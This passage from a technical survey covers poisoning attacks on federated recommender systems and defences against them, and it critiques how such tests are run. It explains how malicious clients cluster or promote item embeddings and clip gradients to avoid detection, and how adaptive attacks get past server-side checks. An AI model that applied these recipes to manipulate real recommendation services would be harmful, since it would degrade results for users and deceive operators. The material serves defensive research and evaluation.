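UNION protects the overall arrangement of the item embeddings. *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* proposes it as a defence against ClusterAttack, an untargeted attack from the same paper.

In ClusterAttack, each malicious client sorts the item embeddings into K groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. It then computes the attacker's loss,

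L = Σ |v_j − c_j|²,

where c_j is the centre of item j's group. The client sends the gradient of this loss, which pulls every item towards its group's centre. Items in the same group end up with similar scores for any given user, so their order in the rankings becomes almost arbitrary. The attacker increases K if the groups fail to contract and reduces it if they contract easily.

To avoid notice, malicious clients limit the length of each item's gradient. They first compute honest gradients from their own data and find the mean and standard deviation of those gradients' lengths. The limit for each item is the mean plus a random multiple, between 0 and 3, of the standard deviation.

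With 1% malicious clients, ClusterAttack lowered HR@5 by 31% to 39% across two recommenders and two datasets. The best of the other attacks lowered it by 14% to 17%, and FedAttack by 5% to 7%. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M, HR@5 fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, a difference of about 65 users out of 6,000. The server selected 50 clients per round, so about 60% of rounds would have had no malicious client.

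UNION changes the training on honest devices and adds a check on the server. Each honest client trains on an extra contrastive loss, which brings some embeddings together and pushes others apart. For every item v in its history, it picks another item v⁺ from the history and 15 items v⁻ from outside it, and adds

−ln( e^(v·v⁺) / (e^(v·v⁺) + Σ e^(v·v⁻)) )

to its normal loss. Over many clients, this tends to spread the item embeddings evenly, the opposite of what ClusterAttack does.

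The server then applies each client's gradient to a separate copy of the item embeddings, draws 500 random items and calculates the average squared distance between pairs of them. It uses a statistical test to check whether the resulting numbers, one per client, form one group or two. If there are two, it discards the uploads in the smaller group. It passes the remaining updates to another robust rule, such as MultiKrum or norm clipping.

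The server's check depends on clients training with an extra contrastive loss. The numbers for honest and malicious uploads largely overlapped without this loss but formed two well-separated groups with it. An honest device that has not yet installed the new software might therefore look malicious.

The next table shows HR@5 for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M with 5% malicious clients. Without an attack or a defence it was 3.55%.

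| Attack | No defence | UNION and MultiKrum | UNION and norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAttack | 3.20% | 3.44% | 3.49% |
| Small noise added to the average gradient | 3.15% | 3.45% | 3.46% |
| Noise opposed to the average gradient | 2.79% | 3.45% | 3.46% |
| ClusterAttack | 1.95% | 3.29% | 3.35% |

The two combinations kept at least 93% of the original accuracy. The table does not separate UNION's contribution from that of the other rule, but in the tests with 1% malicious clients, neither MultiKrum nor norm clipping alone stopped ClusterAttack.

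The paper also tests an attacker who knows about UNION and adds the contrastive loss to the attack. This weakened the attack. Under UNION and MultiKrum, the drop in accuracy shrank from 4.8% to 0.7%, and under UNION and norm clipping it disappeared. An attacker cannot easily cluster embeddings and spread them out at the same time. Because HR@5 with norm clipping was slightly above its original value, UNION can't have reduced accuracy much there.

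A different attack could still leave the measured spread unchanged. For example, rotating all item embeddings about the origin preserves every distance between them but changes their dot products with user embeddings. The paper does not test such an attack.

UNION is also unlikely to detect the promotion of a single item. A random sample of 500 films out of 3,706 includes the target only 13% of the time. When it does, the target appears in 499 of the 124,750 pairs, or 0.4%, so moving it barely changes the average. The UNION paper tests only untargeted attacks, and the PoisonFRS and PIECK papers do not test UNION.

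The contrastive loss also makes uploads larger. An average MovieLens client using 15 items from outside its history for each item in it would send gradients for about half the catalogue, compared with less than a tenth under ordinary BPR training.

### Regularisation on honest clients

The defence in the PIECK paper runs entirely on honest clients' devices. It is designed to make popular items less useful to an attacker, who could otherwise model the target item on them or use them as stand-ins for users.

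Each honest client first identifies popular items in the same way as a PIECK attacker. It then trains on

L_def = L − β·R₁ − γ·R₂,

where L is its normal loss and β and γ set the strength of the two added terms. R₁ is the average cosine similarity between popular items and the unpopular items in the client's data, with more weight on the most popular items. Subtracting it from the loss makes the two kinds of item more alike, so an attacker has less to imitate. R₂ measures the difference between the client's user embedding and those of popular items, and subtracting it pushes them apart.

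Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious clients. These are the results for PIECK-UEA, the version that uses popular items in place of users:

| Defence | Matrix factorisation, ER@10 | Matrix factorisation, HR@10 | Neural network, ER@10 | Neural network, HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 57.7% | 100% | 45.4% |
| Norm clipping | 0.1% | 55.3% | 100% | 45.2% |
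| Median | 0% | 54.9% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Krum | 0% | 51.3% | 100% | 44.1% |
| Regularisation | 0% | 55.9% | 0% | 43.7% |

Regularisation lowered accuracy by just under two percentage points for both recommenders. In matrix factorisation, norm clipping protected almost as well and lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The evidence for regularisation is stronger in the neural recommender, because all six existing defences left the target in every user's top ten. Regularisation also reduced exposure under the A-hum attack to zero, although neither regularisation term was designed for that attack.

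The median's success in matrix factorisation is surprising, since Zhang and colleagues argue that false updates for the target usually outnumber honest ones. A possible reason, based on the formula in their paper, is that honest updates were still the majority in this dataset. An average client has 106 interactions and samples as many unchosen films, so it has a 6.7% chance of sampling any given film that nobody has chosen. With 5% malicious clients, about 44% of the updates for that film are false. Honest updates would lose their majority if more than about 6.3% of clients were malicious, and a much smaller share would be enough on sparser data. In the neural recommender, an honest majority was evidently not enough for the median to work.

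R₁ was designed to counter PIECK-IPE, which makes the target item resemble popular items, and R₂ to counter PIECK-UEA. In matrix factorisation, however, R₁ alone reduced the target's exposure to zero under PIECK-UEA but only to 26% under PIECK-IPE. R₂ alone left exposure under PIECK-UEA at 69%. With both terms, exposure under PIECK-IPE was 1.3% in the top ten and 7% in the top 20.

On MovieLens-1M, the defence added only 0.5 seconds of computing time per round for matrix factorisation and 1.1 seconds for the neural recommender. However, a client must take part several times before it can identify popular items, and it trains without protection until then. If the server selects 1% of clients per round, an average client waits about 100 rounds between selections.

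Regularisation does not require honest updates to outnumber false ones for every item, which makes it one of the more promising approaches for rarely rated items. The existing tests use MovieLens-100K, which is too dense to test this well. A catalogue like Steam's, where most items have few honest updates, would be better. Tests should also include an attack that looks for another substitute for user embeddings, because the attacker receives the client software.

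### Limits on accounts and item counts

An operator can also make malicious accounts harder to create, for instance by requiring a verified phone number or linking each client to one physical device. How much these limits help depends on how many accounts an attack needs. PoisonFRS needed about one fake user on Steam, which no practical limit on registration would prevent. If another defence forces the attacker to control 1% of clients, the same limits become a serious obstacle on a large platform.

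A server can also check how many items a client updates. This would catch a simple PSMU client, as well as a ClusterAttack client, which sends gradients for the whole catalogue. Attackers can avoid the check by updating a more typical number of items.

The PoisonFRS paper gives the only direct evidence of this among the attacks described here. Yin and colleagues examined a fake user on Yelp that updated 83 items in total, close to the average of 76 for genuine users. Genuine users' totals ranged from 28 to 2,046, with a standard deviation of 95, so a limit low enough to catch the fake user would also exclude many genuine ones.

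Judging by the paper's figures, a better way to spot fake users in this experiment would have been for the server to compare the items each client updated from round to round. The average Yelp user has 39 interactions, one of which Yin and colleagues withheld for testing. The other 38, plus an equal number of unchosen items, make 76, which is also the average number of items a genuine client updated over all of training. Genuine clients therefore seem to have kept the same items in every round. The fake user updated up to 60 items per round and 83 in total, so its list must have changed. The check would not work in a system where honest clients sample new unchosen items each round.

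### Removing a detected client's influence

Banning a malicious account stops its future updates but leaves its past ones in the model. Federated unlearning aims to remove a client's influence without retraining from scratch. Yuan and colleagues mention FRU, an unlearning method for recommenders that reconstructs a damaged system efficiently. They point out that it cannot prevent an attack, and the operator must first identify the malicious clients.

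To undo an attack, the server must subtract the malicious client's updates and also correct the honest clients' updates, because honest clients reacted to the malicious ones. Suppose an attacker pushes an item's score up by 0.05 in each of 100 rounds, and honest clients respond by pushing it down by 0.04 each round. The score ends up 1 point higher. If the server subtracts only the attacker's total of 5 points, the score is 4 points lower than before the attack. The server can correct the honest updates by, for example, repeating the training from the first false update without the malicious client.

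This requires a record of what each client sent. On Steam, an upload of 62 item gradients with 32 coordinates each takes about 8 kilobytes, so storing one upload from every user for 300 rounds takes about 9 gigabytes. The same record for a million users would take about 2.4 terabytes and would be a privacy risk.

If an attack promoted one item in a matrix factorisation system, the operator could instead reset that item's embedding and retrain it with trusted clients. This is less reliable in a neural recommender, where the attack may also have changed the shared weights. Hijacked accounts sent honest updates before the takeover, and the operator should keep those if it can establish when the takeover happened.

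### Filtering and secure aggregation

Many of these defences inspect individual uploads, which can reveal users' behaviour. Secure aggregation protects users by letting the server learn only the sum of the uploads. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own.

In this example, clients 1 and 2 share the mask 7, clients 1 and 3 share −2, and clients 2 and 3 share 5. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask.

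| Client | True gradient | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | +7 − 2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −7 + 5 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −0.3 | +2 − 5 | −3.3 |
| Sum | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total without seeing any client's gradient. They would hide a false gradient of −30 equally well. The server therefore can't calculate a median, run Krum or remove a suspicious client.

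The masks must also hide which items a client updated. A Steam client would have to send a masked vector for all 5,134 games instead of about 62, which would make its upload 83 times as large.

The conflict is not equally serious for every defence:

| Defence | Needs individual uploads | Works with sums or on the device |
|---|---|---|
| HiCS | Limit on each upload | Memory bank, selection of items, final limit |
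| mixed-RFA | Geometric median | Mean |
| UNION | Check of the embeddings' spread | Contrastive training |
| PIECK's defence | Nothing | Both added terms |
| Item counts | All of it | Nothing |
| Unlearning by replay | All of it | Nothing |

HiCS needs only one change, a way to limit the length of uploads that are hidden from the server. Clients can't be relied on to shorten their own uploads, because a malicious client would ignore the limit. Zero-knowledge proofs address this by letting a client prove that its hidden vector is short enough without revealing anything else about it. The proof takes computing time on the device, and on Steam, with 32 coordinates per game, it would have to cover about 164,000 numbers. It also wouldn't stop malicious clients from sending many short false updates in the same direction.

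The geometric median can be computed from a series of sums. The server sends out a first guess, each client weights its update by one divided by its distance from the guess, and the weighted average becomes the next guess. Secure aggregation can supply the sums for this average. But the server relies on each client to calculate its own weight, so a malicious client can send any weighted vector.

Another compromise is to divide clients into small groups, add up the updates securely within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group totals. Larger groups give more privacy but are more likely to include a malicious client. If 5% of clients are malicious, about 60% of groups of ten contain none, but only 36% of groups of twenty.

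Rarely rated items are a problem here too. Steam's 3,753 users would form about 375 groups of ten, but an average game gets updates from only about 44 honest clients, including those that sampled it as unchosen. More than 300 groups would therefore have a total of zero for that game, making the median zero. The server could leave out the empty groups if each group reported how many of its members had updated the game, but in a sparse catalogue that number would often be one, and the group's total would then reveal a single client's gradient.

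## Measuring an attack and a defence

To measure an attack and a defence, a tester trains the same recommender four times: with neither, with only the attack, with only the defence, and with both. The defence-only run shows how much the defence lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. All other settings must stay the same, or a difference in set-up may look like damage, which may have happened when Rong and colleagues reran PipAttack.

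The tester chooses a dataset, a target item, the fraction of malicious clients, the round in which the attack starts, the aggregation rule, and how to measure exposure and accuracy. In the PoisonFRS paper, Yin and colleagues compare their attack with eight others on four datasets and show how much these choices matter.

### Datasets and accounts

The table converts the paper's malicious fractions into approximate numbers of accounts.

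| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per item | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 3,753 | 5,134 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 19 |
| Yelp | 14,575 | 25,602 | 22 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 73 |
| MovieLens-10M | 69,878 | 10,673 | 937 | 21 | 35 | 70 | 349 |
| MovieLens-20M | 138,493 | 26,740 | 748 | 42 | 69 | 138 | 692 |

An attacker with 0.03% of clients has one account in the Steam dataset and about 42 in MovieLens-20M, so a tester should report the number of accounts as well as the percentage. Steam is too small for a test at 0.01%, which would be less than half an account.

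Data cleaning can change the result of an attack test. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, warn that the more heavily researchers filter a dataset, the less general their conclusions are. Their own experiments leave out items with fewer than five interactions, which is reasonable in a study of accuracy but would remove the items that are easiest to promote in an attack test.

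Yin and colleagues withhold each user's last interaction for testing. Users stop at different dates, so the model trains on some interactions that happened after those it must predict. Hidasi and Czapp show that this makes the task easier than it would be in a live system. Splitting the data at a single date avoids this problem. It also reduces the effect of tied timestamps. About 27% of the ratings in Hidasi and Czapp's version of MovieLens-10M share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, so the order of those ratings is unknown.

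### PoisonFRS against its rivals

The next table shows ER@5, which Yin and colleagues call the hit ratio. The target was the least-rated item, and the attack started at round 50 of 300. Each cell gives the result with the mean, then with the median.

| Dataset | Malicious fraction | FedRecAttack | PipAttack | PoisonFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.03% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
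| Steam | 0.05% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Steam | 0.1% | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Steam | 0.5% | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Yelp | 0.03% | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Yelp | 0.05% | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| Yelp | 0.1% | 0.22 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
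| MovieLens-10M | 0.03% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.38 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.05% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.1% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.5% | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.03% to 0.5% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

PSMU scored 0.00 in every one of these tests, and the five attacks that use only false data never exceeded 0.05.

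PipAttack's zeros seem to conflict with the original paper, in which it reached every user. But Zhang and colleagues gave it 10% of clients on MovieLens-1M, about 600 accounts, and 5% on the Amazon phone data, about 660. These fractions are at least ten times the largest in the table. Yin and colleagues also ran larger attacks on Yelp, with the mean:

| Malicious fraction | Accounts | Bandwagon | FedRecAttack | PipAttack | PSMU | PoisonFRS |
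|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 146 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 729 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1,458 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

PipAttack reached only 24% of users with 10% malicious clients, so the malicious fraction cannot be the whole explanation. Its original tests used a neural recommender, although Rong and colleagues also reached 95% of users with it on matrix factorisation. Tuning may matter too, since Zhang and colleagues set the weight of PipAttack's popularity loss separately for each dataset. On MovieLens they used 60 for 10% malicious clients and 20 for larger fractions. Yin and colleagues do not list the weights they used.

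They attribute PSMU's failure to sparse data. That does not easily explain its score of zero on MovieLens-10M, where users have rated 143 films on average. The average in MovieLens-1M is not much higher, at 166, and three PSMU clients had reached everyone there. The server in PSMU's original tests added up the updates, whereas here it averaged them item by item, so the attack may have needed new settings. Before comparing a new attack with an old one, a tester should reproduce the old attack's published result. If that fails, a score of zero may reflect a faulty set-up.

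FedRecAttack's results on Yelp are also odd. With median aggregation, exposure rose from 0.26 with 7 accounts to 0.63 with 15, then fell to 0.31 with 73. Yin and colleagues report one figure per test and no measure of spread, so this could be chance. Several runs with different random seeds would show whether it is.

### Starting round, aggregation rule and accuracy

Targeted and untargeted attacks can benefit from different starting times. PoisonFRS, a targeted attack, worked better on Yelp with a later start. In their work on sparse aggregation, Zhang and colleagues found that the untargeted Spattack tended to do more damage on Steam the earlier it started. The version of Spattack that cancels honest gradients only stops the model from improving, so it achieves little once the model has converged, but the version that sends random noise can still ruin a trained model. A tester should try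 an early, a middle and a late start, and report both peak exposure and exposure at the end of training.

A small change in the number of fake users can determine whether an aggregation rule appears to work. On MovieLens-10M with 21 fake users, clipping updates to a length of 3 cut PoisonFRS's exposure from 0.99 to 0.19, and both the median and HiCS cut it to 0.38. With 35 fake users, exposure was at least 0.99 under all three. Adding fake users until the defence fails, and reporting that number, is therefore more informative than testing a single fraction.

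The PoisonFRS tables do not include accuracy for genuine users, so they cannot show whether the attack also makes other recommendations worse. In the PipAttack paper, Zhang and colleagues measured both accuracy and how well the attack promoted its target item. They point out that an attacker has a reason to preserve accuracy, since only an accurate recommender will have many users to see the promoted item.

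### Why one account can be enough

Suppose k honest clients and one PoisonFRS fake user update the target item in every round, and the server averages their updates. The fake user's update covers the full remaining distance to its chosen destination, so the average covers 1/(k + 1) of that distance per round, not counting the honest clients' opposing updates.

If nobody on Steam owns a game, about 22 users would sample it as one of their unchosen items. One fake user then closes 4.3% of the target's remaining distance to its destination each round, leaving practically none after 250 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.05, each honest client can push back by at most 0.05 times the length of its user embedding. Together, the 22 clients can keep the target at most about 1.1 times the length of a typical user embedding away from its destination.

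When 1,000 honest clients update a game, the same fake user closes only 0.1% of the distance per round, or 22% over 250 rounds. The honest clients' combined resistance can also be about 45 times as strong.

This explains the results with the mean but not those with the median. One false update among 23 can't move the median outside the range of the honest updates, yet exposure on Steam with a single account was 0.98 under both the median and Krum. The target probably received far fewer honest updates than random sampling implies. In the PoisonFRS paper's pseudocode, the server combines an item's updates from the users who have interacted with it, and the least-rated item might have only one such user. But elsewhere in the paper, Yin and colleagues include sampled items that genuine users haven't interacted with in those users' updates. Without knowing how many honest updates the target received,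 we can treat the result only as weak evidence against the median for other items.

A better test would use several target items at each popularity level, for example items that receive about 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 honest updates per round. The PipAttack and PoisonFRS papers both test only the item with the fewest ratings, which cannot show how quickly protection improves as honest updates increase.

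Mao and colleagues varied the target item's popularity in their study of centralised recommenders. With fake users equal to 0.1% of real ones, their attack raised a popular item's exposure in the top 20 from 0.54% to 0.93%. Reporting only the final figure would make the increase of 0.39 percentage points look more than twice as large, so testers must subtract the exposure rate without an attack when the target is popular.

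### Ranking against 100 random items

To save time, some researchers rank each user's withheld item against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show that this can make the worse of two recommenders score higher, even when the experimenter averages the scores over unlimited repetitions. Zhang and colleagues used this sampled ranking in the Spattack experiments.

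If an item's true rank is r among n items, a random other item ranks above it with probability (r − 1) / (n − 1), so the number of sampled items above it follows a binomial distribution. On Steam, an average of 2.9 of the 100 sampled items rank above an item whose true rank is 150th, which gives that item an 83% chance of counting as a top-five hit. Hidasi and Czapp give a similar example, in which an item ranked 1,490th of 10,000 has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20.

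Krichene and Rendle compare three invented recommenders on five users and 10,000 items, using 99 sampled items:

| Recommender | True ranks of the withheld items | True HR@10 | Sampled HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Recommender C is the only one that puts a withheld item in anyone's top ten, but A looks best in the sampled test.

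This method can hide an attack. If malicious clients push every Steam user's withheld item from 3rd place to 60th, the true HR@5 falls from 1 to 0, but the sampled HR@5 falls only from 1.00 to 0.99. The collapse Zhang and colleagues found under Spattack is still convincing, because accuracy fell to the level of random guessing or below. Small differences between defences in those experiments are less reliable.

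Sampling would also exaggerate the effect of a targeted attack. A target that ranks 150th for every user would appear to have an ER@5 of 0.83, although it is in nobody's top five. The PipAttack experiments avoid this error by ranking all items outside each user's training history.

Krichene and Rendle offer a correction, which estimates the true rank from the rank r̃ among m sampled items:

r̂ = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1) / m.

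On Steam with 100 samples, an item that ranks second against the samples gets an estimated rank of 52. The corrected HR@5 therefore counts only items that beat all 100 samples, but an item that truly ranks 52nd beats them all 37% of the time. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) likewise reports that sample-based estimates can have substantial errors when K is small.

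Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling wherever possible, and *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) advises against it for small datasets. Ranking all items for every Steam user takes about 19 million dot products, which an ordinary computer can do easily.

### Attackers who know too much and defences that face no opponent

An attack can look dangerous because the experimenter gives the attacker information that a real attacker would lack. The strongest Spattack variants have access to every honest client's gradients, and PipAttack received popularity labels from the full dataset. The paper on the other *Spattack*, which targets user subgroups, likewise criticises centralised attacks for needing the complete interaction history. Rerunning an attack without this information shows how much the attack depends on it.

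Defences are often tested against attackers who do not know about them. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also criticise researchers for testing defences in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings. They built a common benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning in general. They note that rules such as Krum and the median can counter simple gradient reversal, so stopping that attack is only a minimum requirement for a defence.

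For a stronger test, the tester can adapt the attack to the defence. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, do this with gradient ascent:

1. Start from the current shared model.
2. Change it by gradient ascent so that its loss on benign data rises.
3. Take the difference between the changed and original models as the false update.
4. Adjust the update's length so that it passes the server's rule.

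MinMax, a related method in the FLPoison benchmark, does not require knowledge of the rule. It finds the largest false update whose distance from every benign update is no greater than the largest distance between any two benign updates. In a recommender, the attacker would apply either method item by item. HiCS limits movement per round, so a test against it should also give the adapted attack many rounds.

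### Benign users with unusual tastes

Average accuracy can hide the harm that a filter does to users with rare tastes. If HR@10 falls from 0.50 to 0.10 for 5% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall figure falls by only 0.02. A tester should report accuracy separately for users with rare tastes, along with the share of benign updates that the server rejects.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested several aggregation rules on an image classifier trained across 1,000 clients that held different kinds of data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, the trimmed mean or norm clipping, 84.2% with the median, 81.1% with Bulyan and only 46.9% with Krum.

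The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues includes the Mimic attack, which exploits such differences between clients. All malicious clients copy one benign client's update. Each copy is a normal update, but together they give the copied client more influence and the others less. In a recommender, the attackers could copy someone with mainstream tastes, making a filter more likely to reject updates from users with rare tastes.

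### Are realistic attacks too small to matter?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research exaggerates the danger of poisoning. They study untargeted attacks on systems with thousands to billions of client devices, and think an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier studies often assumed 20% to 50%. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control even 25% of them.

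Model poisoning requires the attacker to break into devices and then keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25. At that price, 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million before wages. They add that someone with so many compromised phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

In their experiments, robust aggregation rules lost less than 1% of accuracy in most settings when 1% of clients were malicious, and simple norm clipping protected as well as more complex rules. They also call plain averaging highly robust, but their figures support this less well. Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on handwritten characters and from 85.4% to 76.4% on shopping records. They describe a smaller fall, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant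 for a commercial service.

Their argument also assumes that the operator already prevents attackers from creating large numbers of fake accounts. Zhang and colleagues in effect dispute this in their work on sparse aggregation, where they say that an attacker can easily register new accounts on an online shop. These accounts can send false gradients without anyone's phone being hacked, so the cost of a botnet is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a service with open registration.

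The other objection concerns rarely rated items. In the classifiers that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested, every selected client updates the whole model. In a recommender, by contrast, attackers can match the honest updates for an item nobody has chosen by controlling a small share of clients, 0.6% on Steam. This share is roughly the average number of interactions per user divided by the number of items. For a shop with half a million products and 50 interactions per user, it is 0.01%, the level that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Their argument is therefore strong for untargeted attacks on a service that verifies its clients, but much weaker for attacks that promote an obscure product in a large catalogue.

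Evidence from live systems would help settle the dispute. Shejwalkar and colleagues name deployments that predict words, recognise speech and assess credit risk, but none that recommends products. The PipAttack, PSMU and PoisonFRS experiments are simulations on public datasets, so they can't show how many fake accounts a real operator would catch.

### Reading a results table

The following results are invented. A service has 20,000 genuine users, and the attacker adds 20 fake accounts. Before the test, the operator decides that the defence passes if every exposure rate stays within 0.01 of its value in the first column and HR@10 falls by no more than 0.01 for any group of users. The adapted attack is one that the tester has redesigned to get past the defence. Each figure is the average of five runs with full rankings, and no run differs from that average by more than 0.003.

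| Invented results | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | No attack, defence | Attack, defence | Adapted attack, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER@10, item with 3 ratings | 0.000 | 0.940 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.310 |
| ER@10, item with 60 ratings | 0.002 | 0.710 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| ER@10, item with 2,000 ratings | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| HR@10, all genuine users | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.176 |
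| HR@10, tenth of users with the rarest tastes | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

The second column shows that the attack works, since it puts the least-rated item in the top ten of 94% of eligible users. Accuracy hardly changes, so an operator who monitored only HR@10 would miss the attack. The defence appears to succeed in the fourth column, where all three exposure rates are within 0.004 of their original values and overall accuracy is only 0.005 lower.

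The defence still fails. The adapted attack shows the least-rated item to about 6,200 people, although the two more popular items stay within the limit. The defence also lowers HR@10 for users with rare tastes from 0.121 to 0.074 when there is no attack, a 39% loss. The operator could deal with the adapted attack by making accounts harder to create and repeating the test with fewer than 20 accounts, but users with rare tastes would still get worse recommendations.
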